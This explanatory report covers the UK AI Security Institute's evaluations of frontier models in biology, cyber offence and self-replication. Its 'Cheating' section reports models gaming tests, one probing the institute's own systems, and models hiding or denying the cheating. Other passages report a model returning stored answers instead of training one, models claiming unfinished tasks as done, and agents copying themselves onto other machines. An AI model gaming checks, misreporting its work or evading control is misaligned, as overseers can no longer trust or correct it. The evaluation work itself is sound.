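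AI agents did worse at completing long tasks. AISI asked agents to design plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. The agents could find the right DNA sequences in online databases even when the instructions did not name them, but they struggled to complete a design, for instance because they joined the pieces in the wrong order. AISI still suggested that AI might cut the work from weeks to days, presumably with a person correcting such mistakes.

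### What 4.7 times the odds means

These tests measure the model alone. To find out whether a model helps people, AISI asked non-experts to write a protocol for recovering a virus, which means producing live virus from its genetic material. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with an AI model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

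The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A 50% chance of success gives odds of 0.5/0.5, or 1, and a 10% chance gives odds of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 does not multiply the probability by 4.7, which would turn a 50% chance into 235%. If *p* is the success rate with the internet alone, the rate with AI is 4.7*p* / (1 − *p* + 4.7*p*). AISI did not give either group's success rate, so the table uses three invented rates.

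| Success rate with the internet alone | Rate with AI at 4.7 times the odds | Range for 2.8 to 7.9 times the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 2.8% to 7.4% |
| 10% | 34% | 24% to 47% |
| 50% | 82% | 74% to 89% |

In the first row, AI makes success about 4.5 times as likely, though more than 95% of people still fail. In the last row, it makes success only 1.6 times as likely, but 32 more people in every 100 succeed. A government would want to know which row is closest to the truth, and it can't tell from the odds ratio alone.

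The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, because the whole interval is far above 1, the value for no effect. The study must also have been fairly large. If this is the usual 95% interval, a simple comparison of two equal groups would have needed at least about 260 protocols to produce one this narrow.

### From the page to the laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work, the step after writing a protocol, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which the American non-profit Active Site published in February 2026. They gave 153 people with minimal experience of biology laboratory tasks relevant to producing a virus. Some could use AI models, while a control group had only the internet. The models made no significant difference. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, four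 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five in the control group.

Nine successes are too few to rule out a moderate effect. If the groups were about equal in size, the odds ratio was roughly 0.8, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 3, so AI could have made success much less likely or tripled the odds. A very large benefit from those models is improbable.

Wrong answers from the models were part of the problem, along with a lack of practical skill. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio, an American biosecurity non-profit, and the think-tank RAND later read the participants' conversations and also found frequent bad advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

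Novices may also get less help from a model than it could give. The Hindustan Times reported results from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. Leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% alone. Novices who took the test with a model's help scored 28%, which was higher than the experts' average but only about half what the latest models scored. Perhaps the novices did not know what to ask, or which answers to trust.

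AISI has described its own laboratory studies, which suggest that models help novices more than the trial by Hong and colleagues found, and so may pose a greater security risk. Novices with a model could succeed at hard tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But the Trends Report gives no figures for a comparison group, and the link between use and success may arise because persistent people both ask more questions and finish more experiments. Until AISI publishes the studies in full, the trial by Hong and colleagues is the better public evidence about laboratory work, although it tested models from mid-2025 and later ones may make fewer mistakes.

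### Agents that rebuild biological tools

By October 2026 the institute was also testing whether agents could build specialised software for biology. Some of this software consists of AI models that predict the shapes of proteins or design new molecules. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black explained in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that biosecurity researchers at first treated these models as a separate risk from chatbots. They expected chatbots to help novices and biological models to extend what experts could do. A coding agent that can build a biological model for its user makes that distinction less clear. It also weakens the common precaution of describing a tool in a paper but withholding its code.

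In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), from the institute and SecureBio, tested that precaution by asking four agents to rebuild three tools. ProteinMPNN proposes a chain of amino acids that should fold into a given shape. RFdiffusion3 generates protein structures, and the team tested only one basic function of it. The third designs drug-like molecules. Its code is private, and the team withheld its name because it is commercially sensitive.

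Each agent had 12 hours in a sandbox with one graphics processor and no internet access. It received the training data and either the paper's abstract or its full text, and made three attempts under each condition. The score is the rebuilt tool's result on one chosen measure, as a percentage of the original's. These are the averages with the full paper:

| Agent | Private molecule tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
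|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.6% (copied structures) |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score on RFdiffusion3 is misleading because the agent returned structures from a stored table instead of training a model to generate proteins. Between 86% and 98% of those structures were nearly identical to known proteins. Claude Opus 5 reached 60% on its best attempt, but at least 99 of its 100 structures had no beta sheets, a basic element of many natural proteins. Of the original tool's 100 structures, 98 had them. Muthupandiyan and colleagues counted no attempt on this tool as a clear success. The time limit may partly explain this, since the original developers' training code also scored zero after 12 hours.

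The successes also call for some caution, because a score above 100% shows only that an agent optimised for the chosen measure, not that it built a better tool. For the private tool, that measure was the share of outputs that were chemically valid molecules, which does not indicate whether any would work as a drug. The agents may also have benefited from remembering ProteinMPNN, which dates from 2022 and has public code. A grading model found signs of recalled details in 17 of the 24 attempts to rebuild it, compared with 3 of 24 for the private tool.

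Withholding the full paper made little difference. On ProteinMPNN, the agents averaged 84.5% with the abstract alone and 92.2% with the paper. An attempt cost between $13 and $31 on average, depending on the tool. Muthupandiyan and colleagues concluded that withholding code is not enough to control a tool's capabilities. But the team had supplied the training data, which someone copying a tool would have to find and prepare, so developers and governments may have more success restricting dangerous data than descriptions of software.

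### Secrecy and limited access

AISI named no model or company in the Trends Report because it wanted to illustrate broad trends, not compare products. It may also have withheld names because it needs companies' goodwill, though it did not give that reason. Anonymous results are reasonable for a minister who wants to know how fast AI is advancing, but less useful to a hospital or bank that has to choose a model, especially as AISI found that some recent systems resisted attack far better than others. Anonymity also prevents outsiders from repeating a test on the same model. AISI has since named models in ReproBAIT and many of its other 2026 publications, so anonymity is not always necessary.

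The case for withholding methods is stronger. A detailed marking scheme for a dangerous protocol would list what the protocol needs, and published questions can end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. But if the methods are secret, readers cannot judge whether the questions are fair or the marking is right. AISI said in May 2024 that it was setting up an external panel to review future publications. Confidential review of this kind could answer much of the objection if the reviewers see the tests themselves. ReproBAIT is also a useful precedent, because the team published every score, the costs and example instructions without identifying the private tool.

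Limited access mostly makes models look weaker than they are. AISI often cannot train a model further for a particular task, does not give it as much computing power as possible, and does not always build a scaffold to suit it. A determined user with more time might get better results. In May 2024 the institute tested its scaffold on GAIA, a public test of AI assistants, and the scaffold scored 25%, against 32% for the best available. Companies also sometimes supply a version with different safeguards from those on the public product, so a test result may not describe what customers can do with the public version.

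Even a perfect test of a model's knowledge would not show how much real harm the model could cause. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that releasing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. AISI accepts that performance on controlled tasks may not carry over to real conditions. It has also warned that tests could understate the risk, because people may use models in ways that testers did not anticipate. The contrast between AISI's protocol study and the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that scores on written tests are best treated as a reason to run laboratory studies rather than as an estimate of danger.

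### Effects on releases and policy

Developers have received the institute's findings, but it is harder to establish what they did with them. In May 2024 AISI sent each company detailed results for its own model, and Anthropic and OpenAI had the joint findings before they released Sonnet and o1. AISI said in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) that it also shares its chemistry and biology work with British officials and allied governments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) claimed that the institute's findings strengthen safeguards and help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", but did not name a release that any company had delayed or changed.

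SecureBio has a clearer claim to influence in biology. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all added precautions in 2025, when they could no longer rule out that their models might help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. The Hindustan Times reported that results like those from the Virology Capabilities Test had influenced such decisions. The institute's private results raised the same concern and may have contributed to the decisions, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

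The institute's tests are also only loosely linked to government policy. In October 2026 the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly as computing and access to models. In the announcement, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reprinted, the government warned that AI could "lower barriers to harmful activity" and compared the new lab to the institute in its ability to attract technical staff. Both the institute's tests and other people's had produced evidence for that warning.

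The institute has described a more direct role for itself in setting standards. In September 2026 the prime minister committed Britain to working towards principles for the secure development of the most capable systems. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the practices that the institute thinks companies most urgently need, based partly on three years of testing. The institute hopes these practices will later inform formal technical standards, but it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

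## Cyber tests of task length and simulated attacks

The institute measures models' hacking skills with short exercises and simulated attacks. Each exercise tests one skill, and the suite has enough of them to show a trend. A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network in which an agent must carry out a long attack, which tests whether a model can combine skills for many hours without help. The institute's first two ranges were The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, and a model had completed both by May 2026. In December the institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken control of a much harder network that the institute had expected to withstand every model released that year.

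### Exercises at four levels

Each exercise is a capture-the-flag task, in which the model has to find a hidden flag. The tasks test skills such as finding weaknesses in software, working out what a program does without its source code, and cryptography. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the suite has 96 tasks, and a fixed subset of 70 allows comparisons with older models. AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them.

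The table shows the number of tasks at each level of the 70-task subset and the April 2026 scores of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reported in The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The last column is the token budget, the cap on how much text the model may read and write in one attempt.

| Level | Experience needed | Tasks | Mythos Preview | Token budget |
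|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security knowledge | 18 | about 95% | 2.5 million |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 | about 85% | 2.5 million |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 | about 93% | 50 million |
| Expert | Over 10 years | 8 | 73% | 50 million |

Mythos Preview scored higher on practitioner tasks than on the easier apprentice ones, most likely because it had 20 times as many tokens for the practitioner tasks. The scores at the top and bottom of the table are therefore not directly comparable.

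Success on apprentice tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded in almost three-quarters of its attempts. The expert score is the least certain of the four because the subset has only eight tasks, so each is worth 12.5 percentage points.

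### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The agent starts with a foothold and has to steal data from a protected internal database. The route has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. These systems run equipment in places like power plants and factories.

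An agent may use up to 100 million tokens in one attempt at The Last Ones. That is far more text than a model can take in at once, so the scaffold condenses earlier parts of the record as the attempt goes on.

An agent must complete the steps in order, so if it gets stuck on one, its ability to do the later ones goes untested. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that come before the industrial ones, so the test showed almost nothing about whether it could attack industrial equipment. The number of steps completed also doesn't show why an agent failed. It may lack the skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan.

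### How a time horizon is calculated

The institute uses a *time horizon* to describe how much human work a model could do, which a score of 73% doesn't show. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need.

The calculation starts with how long each task takes a human expert. These times come from timed attempts by experts for more than a third of the tasks and from experts' estimates for the rest. AISI then runs each model on the tasks, records how often it succeeds, and relates success to task length. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to a chosen level, here 80%.

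METR, which made the measure well known, fits a logistic curve. One way to write it is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the expert's time, *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that *h* is 64 minutes and *b* is 1. Both numbers are invented.

| Expert time | 4 minutes | 16 minutes | 64 minutes | 256 minutes |
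|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes, the point where the curve crosses 80%. This is the time an expert would take, and the model may need more or less. The figure applies only to tasks like those in the suite and to a budget of 2.5 million tokens.

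The horizon is much shorter at 80% than at 50%. In the invented example, the 50% horizon is four times as long as the 80% horizon, but it would be only twice as long if *b* were 2. Converting one horizon into the other therefore requires knowing the slope of the curve.

### How fast the horizon has grown

AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date and reports how long they take to double. If the doubling time is *d* months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, or growth of about 2.8 times a year. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. If the best model has a horizon of 16 minutes, the best model a year later would have a horizon of 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one.

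Some of this apparent acceleration may come from the choice of dates. The February estimate starts in late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and AISI gave no start date for the November one. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, calculated a doubling time of 9.8 months for models since 2019 but only 5.7 months for those since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus used 291 tasks and tested ten professional security experts.

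| Estimate | Kind of task | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, since late 2024 | Hacking | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's data, since late 2024 | Software engineering | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| Lyptus, since 2019 | Hacking | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | Hacking | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

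The three recent estimates are close together although the tasks and human experts differed, so a doubling time of around five months is believable for the period up to early 2026. But the estimates are not fully independent, because Lyptus took its method from METR and AISI calculated the METR figure from METR's results. A flaw in the method could affect all three.

AISI also checked whether its trend depended on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times of 4.1 to 5.0 months. Because growth compounds, that range corresponds to yearly growth of anywhere from 5.3 to 7.6 times.

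### What limits the time horizons

With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, models look weaker than they are. AISI keeps the budget low so that it can compare new models with old ones, and uses a simple scaffold for all of them. Lyptus tested the effect of such a cap on OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, whose 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours with two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million. At the recent rate of progress Lyptus found, a gain of that size would take about ten months.

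The cap may also understate the speed of progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens than older ones. In mid-2026 AISI reported that raising the cap changes the apparent rate of progress at the frontier. A fixed cap is still reasonable for comparing models under equal conditions, but the results are a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could do.

A second problem is that the suite has too few hard tasks. Evaluators can find the point where success falls below 80% only if the model fails often enough. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the cap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt with the cap, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. Evaluators cannot tell from these data whether the horizon for such models is, for example, 15 hours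 or 50. AISI was confident that both models had beaten the 4.7-month trend, but not that they marked the start of a faster one.

The human times are uncertain too, especially for those six tasks, because AISI has only a few timings for them. If every time in the suite were double its true value, the horizons would also double but the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that vary with task length would distort the doubling time. For example, if experts overestimated the long tasks by a larger factor than the short ones, progress would look faster than it was.

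### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the ranges

The ranges are less useful for measuring a trend, since there were only two, but they resemble a real attack more closely. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic later gave AISI a newer version of the same model, which was still in development. This version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that its estimate of the frontier can change with a later version of a model, even without a new release. A test of an early version could therefore understate the capabilities of the version customers eventually receive.

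Ten attempts leave a wide margin of error. A result of 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%, and 3 out of 10 with a rate from about 7% to 65%. The results for The Last Ones alone do not prove that the newer checkpoint was better than the older one or than GPT-5.5. The first completions of Cooling Tower are stronger evidence of improvement.

Both ranges were also easy targets. They had no security staff or defensive software, and agents faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

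### How far behind open-weight models are

Anthropic and OpenAI can monitor use of their models and ban customers who misuse them. Nobody can do this for an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users can strip out its safeguards. The delay before open models catch up is therefore the time defenders have to prepare.

In July 2026 AISI estimated this delay at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on the short exercises and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on the ranges. Lyptus's estimate of 5.7 months is within AISI's 4 to 7 months.

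The headline figure makes the other open model in the study, DeepSeek V4-Pro, look stronger than it was. It trailed by five months on the exercises, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not the best closed model at hacking. V4-Pro's advantage was price. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either version of Opus. An attacker with a fixed budget could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus, although all of those attempts might fail.

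AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) published the joint assessment on 23 July, when Moonshot planned to release the model's weights by 27 July. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the range once in ten attempts.

Kimi K3's average was level with that of Opus 4.6, released five months before it, so the result fits the earlier estimate. Kimi K3's single success came about three months after Mythos Preview's first, which might suggest that the gap had shrunk further, but the average is a better guide because it uses all ten attempts.

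Kimi K3 was further behind on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University based on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target. The leading models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. The two institutes called their assessment preliminary because they could run only some of their tests on the model as Moonshot hosted it.

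### Zero Energy

AISI had written in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models. It spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, helped review the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate sections for office work, administration and research. It has automated defensive software and much stricter controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately include a route for an attacker to find.

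The agent has to gain administrative control of the research section, starting with no login details. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that two OpenAI models had done so in every run they completed. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

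| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs, of those completed | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

The times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Chance is much less of a concern here than on The Last Ones, because 12 successes out of 12 would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 74%.

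The bigger doubts concern the range itself. A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they skipped part of the attack. No security team was watching the network. AISI had switched off one group of Windows protections, which did not work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest security updates. The range had no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies now depend on. OpenAI's safeguards were also off, so the public could not expect the same help from the released models.

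*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that had worked with the institute on token budgets, reached a more cautious conclusion. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but it reported no successful attack on a "fully hardened" one. The two findings are compatible because Zero Energy was hardened only in some respects. Irregular's tests also suggest that evading detection remains difficult. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Zero Energy's perfect scores do not cover this skill, which had improved least, because the test did not measure whether a model could escape the notice of human defenders.

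Despite these limits, the result shows a large advance. In April the best model completed a planted route through a weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts. By December two models could reliably find their own way through a better-protected one. Engadget reported that De Zoete, the institute's head, told the Guardian, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI plans a new version with two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, and stronger barriers between sections.

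### Cheating

A model may also get a high score by breaking the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as using a shortcut or other unintended solution outside the task's scope or against its rules. An agent told to attack one computer might instead search the internet for a published answer, or look for it in the software that runs the test.

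AISI had another language model read the records of its hacking tests and flag cheating. All five models it examined, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat in some of their attempts without being asked. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The measured rates are probably too low because the model reading the records misses some cases. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often than weaker ones, so AISI suspects that how a company trains its model matters more than the model's ability.

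In one case, a set-up mistake made the task impossible to solve. The model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI turned off internet access for Zero Energy. It had left access on during the July 2026 range tests in which agents acted against real people, according to its report on that incident.

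When asked about their conduct, the models often failed to admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable evidence, since many models did not mention the cheating there. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

AISI staff read the transcripts behind its published results, and AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results. Reading transcripts is a reasonable safeguard for 12 attempts at one range, but it is harder to keep up for hundreds of exercises with several attempts each, and human reviewers, like software, can miss a clever shortcut. Cheating also significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

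Cheating makes models look more capable and the token cap makes them look less capable, but the two errors do not simply cancel out. The cap affects every attempt, while undetected cheating would probably be concentrated in a few tasks with a flaw that models can exploit. One such task among the six longest exercises could noticeably change a time horizon.

### Who acted on the results

On 15 April 2026, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the cabinet minister Liz Kendall cited the institute's test of the model in an open letter to business leaders. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* quoted her as saying the institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model it had assessed. She urged company boards to discuss cyber risks regularly and plan for attacks.

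The institute estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months in February, for short hacking exercises only. Both Computer Weekly and techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* relayed the finding more broadly, saying that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months. Rounding 4.7 months to four raises the implied growth from a factor of 5.9 a year to a factor of 8.

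Kendall would probably have warned businesses anyway, since Anthropic had itself announced that Mythos was unusually good at hacking. But without the institute's independent test, she would have had to rely on the company's description of its own product. The earlier results also showed that Mythos was part of a longer trend.

The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, also called models like Mythos "warning shots" in April, but was more measured about what they could do. Clarke's *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers* quotes him as saying they were "not finding new attacks" and reports that he said they were exposing more existing weaknesses. Zero Energy makes that distinction harder to maintain, because the Astra models devised new techniques when they met unfamiliar problems. Attacks outside the laboratory still looked more like Horne's description. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI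 Threat Fears* reported that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that these used known weaknesses. The attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper.

The NCSC responded to Zero Energy with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. He advised organisations to fix known flaws within hours instead of days and to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that Haigh acknowledged none of the practical steps were new. He also warned against taking the test as proof that AI could reliably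 defeat any hardened organisation.

The NCSC is a partner in this work as well as a user of it, so its response is weaker evidence of outside demand than a response from a bank or hospital would be. Published accounts of the two warnings contain plenty of advice but no figures on how many businesses followed it.

Haigh used the institute's measurement of the lag of open-weight models, which he gave as 4 to 6 months, to predict that open models would probably match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027. GPT-6 Astra was already under test in September 2026, so the institute's range of 4 to 7 months would put the earliest such model between January and April 2027. But the institute measured the lag on models that predate the jump in ability between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and open developers may need longer to repeat a jump of that size.

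## The RepliBench test of whether agents could copy themselves

An agent that can break into other computers might also be able to copy itself onto them. It would have to move its scaffold and its model's weights (the numbers that training produces) to another machine and start a working copy there. To stop the agent, someone would then have to find and switch off every copy. In April 2025 the institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills an agent would need to replicate. On part of the benchmark, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models did so more than 60% of the time. The institute has published no newer scores, but in 2026 other researchers showed agents completing simplified versions of the whole replication process.

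### Four abilities

In its *RepliBench* announcement, AISI warned that a self-replicating agent could be anything from a nuisance, like a stubborn spam bot, to a source of costly cyber-attacks, and that the harm might be hard to reverse. Earlier tests covered only parts of self-replication, such as copying weights between machines. AISI wanted a broader measure that would give early warning.

AISI adapted fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to study how a system could fail. The analyst starts from the unwanted event and works backwards through everything that would have to happen first. AISI identified four abilities an agent would need to copy itself, then broke each one down into skills small enough to test.

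| Ability | Example of a task | Results in the 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining model weights | Move weights off a protected server | Models struggled against the more realistic defences |
| Obtaining money and computing power | Open an account with a simulated cloud provider | Models handled providers' websites well but failed the identity check |
| Copying onto the new machines | Start a working copy, which must then do the same | Models struggled |
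| Persisting there | Build a system for controlling a network of machines | Models struggled to build anything robust |

AISI built the tests with Inspect and ran them in a sandbox, simulating outside services where possible. The benchmark has 20 evaluations, also called task families. AISI's announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another.

### What the scores measured

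AISI tested seven models. The best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when AISI counted only the hardest variants. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) identifies that model as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The scoring rule, pass@10, measures how often a model solves a task at least once in ten attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10. This reaches 50% when *p* is about 7%, so a model could pass the 50% mark on a task it nearly always fails. The rule is reasonable for an early warning because it detects abilities a model can't yet use reliably.

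The later figures, from the Frontier AI Trends Report, use a stricter measure, the average success rate over ten attempts at each task, so the rise from under 5% to over 60% reflects a gain in reliability. But they cover only 11 of the 20 evaluations. If the nine left out were harder, 60% is too high for the benchmark as a whole.

An average over 11 evaluations also has a wide margin of error. If the success rates had a standard deviation of 0.35 (an invented but plausible figure), the standard error would be 0.35/√11, or about 11 percentage points. The growth since 2023 is far larger than that, but a five-point gap between two models would mean little.

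In the third quarter of 2025, AISI found that the five best models were good at the early steps (obtaining computing power and money) but still struggled with the late ones (copying themselves onto machines and keeping their access).

The AI Security Institute's list of publications, whose blog section runs to late October 2026, has no later RepliBench results. The closest new work, SandboxEscapeBench from March 2026, tests only one part of replication, which is whether agents can break out of a sandbox.

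### From separate steps to a whole chain

RepliBench tests each skill separately. AISI reasoned that an agent that cannot do all the tasks probably cannot replicate, but did not claim that an agent that passes them all could combine the skills.

The table shows why good scores on separate steps may not add up to success. All the single-try rates are invented.

| | Weights | Computing power | Copying | Persisting | All four |
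|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One try at each step | 80% | 90% | 50% | 40% | 14% |
| Up to five tries at each step | over 99% | over 99% | 97% | 92% | 89% |

In the first row the agent averages 65%, close to the best models' results in 2025. But it has to complete all four steps, and its chance of doing so is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.144. The true figure is higher if success at one step makes success at the next more likely.

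In the second row, the agent can try each step up to five times. This raises its chance of passing a step from *p* to 1 − (1 − *p*)^5, and its chance of completing the chain from 14% to 89%. Even if every failure sent it back to the beginning, five attempts at the whole chain would give it a 54% chance. Multiplying single-try scores could therefore badly underestimate an agent that keeps trying.

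Retrying also has limits, because it doesn't help an agent that lacks a necessary skill or doesn't notice that it has failed. AISI saw some models claim to have finished tasks on which they had taken no action, and others stop early despite instructions to continue. Under pass@10, the testing software picks out any successful attempt among the ten, but an agent on its own would have to do that itself.

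Failed attempts can also get the agent caught. Suppose half of them lead defenders to find the agent and shut it down. Even if the agent can otherwise retry without limit, each step then succeeds with probability 2*p*/(1 + *p*), and the chance of completing all four falls to 32%. How well defenders monitor their networks may matter as much as the agent's skill, but RepliBench scores contain little information about such monitoring.

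### Tests of the whole process in 2026

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested a version of the whole chain in May 2026. Air and colleagues told an agent to break into a second machine, copy a model and its software there, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. The Qwen models copied themselves, but the closed models had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model.

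Some models refused to take part. Air and colleagues left these runs out of their success rates, but the last column below includes them.

| Model | Released | Success, without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
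| Qwen3.5-122B | not stated | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | not stated | 33% | 27% |

Opus went from 6% to 81% in nine months, which suggests that the 2025 RepliBench scores are a poor guide to current models. The results for Qwen3.5-122B also show runs failing at successive steps of a real replication chain. Excluding refusals, the agent took full control of the target in 64% of runs, but located the model files in only 26% and produced a working copy in 19%. More runs failed when it handed the copying over to a second agent than at any other step.

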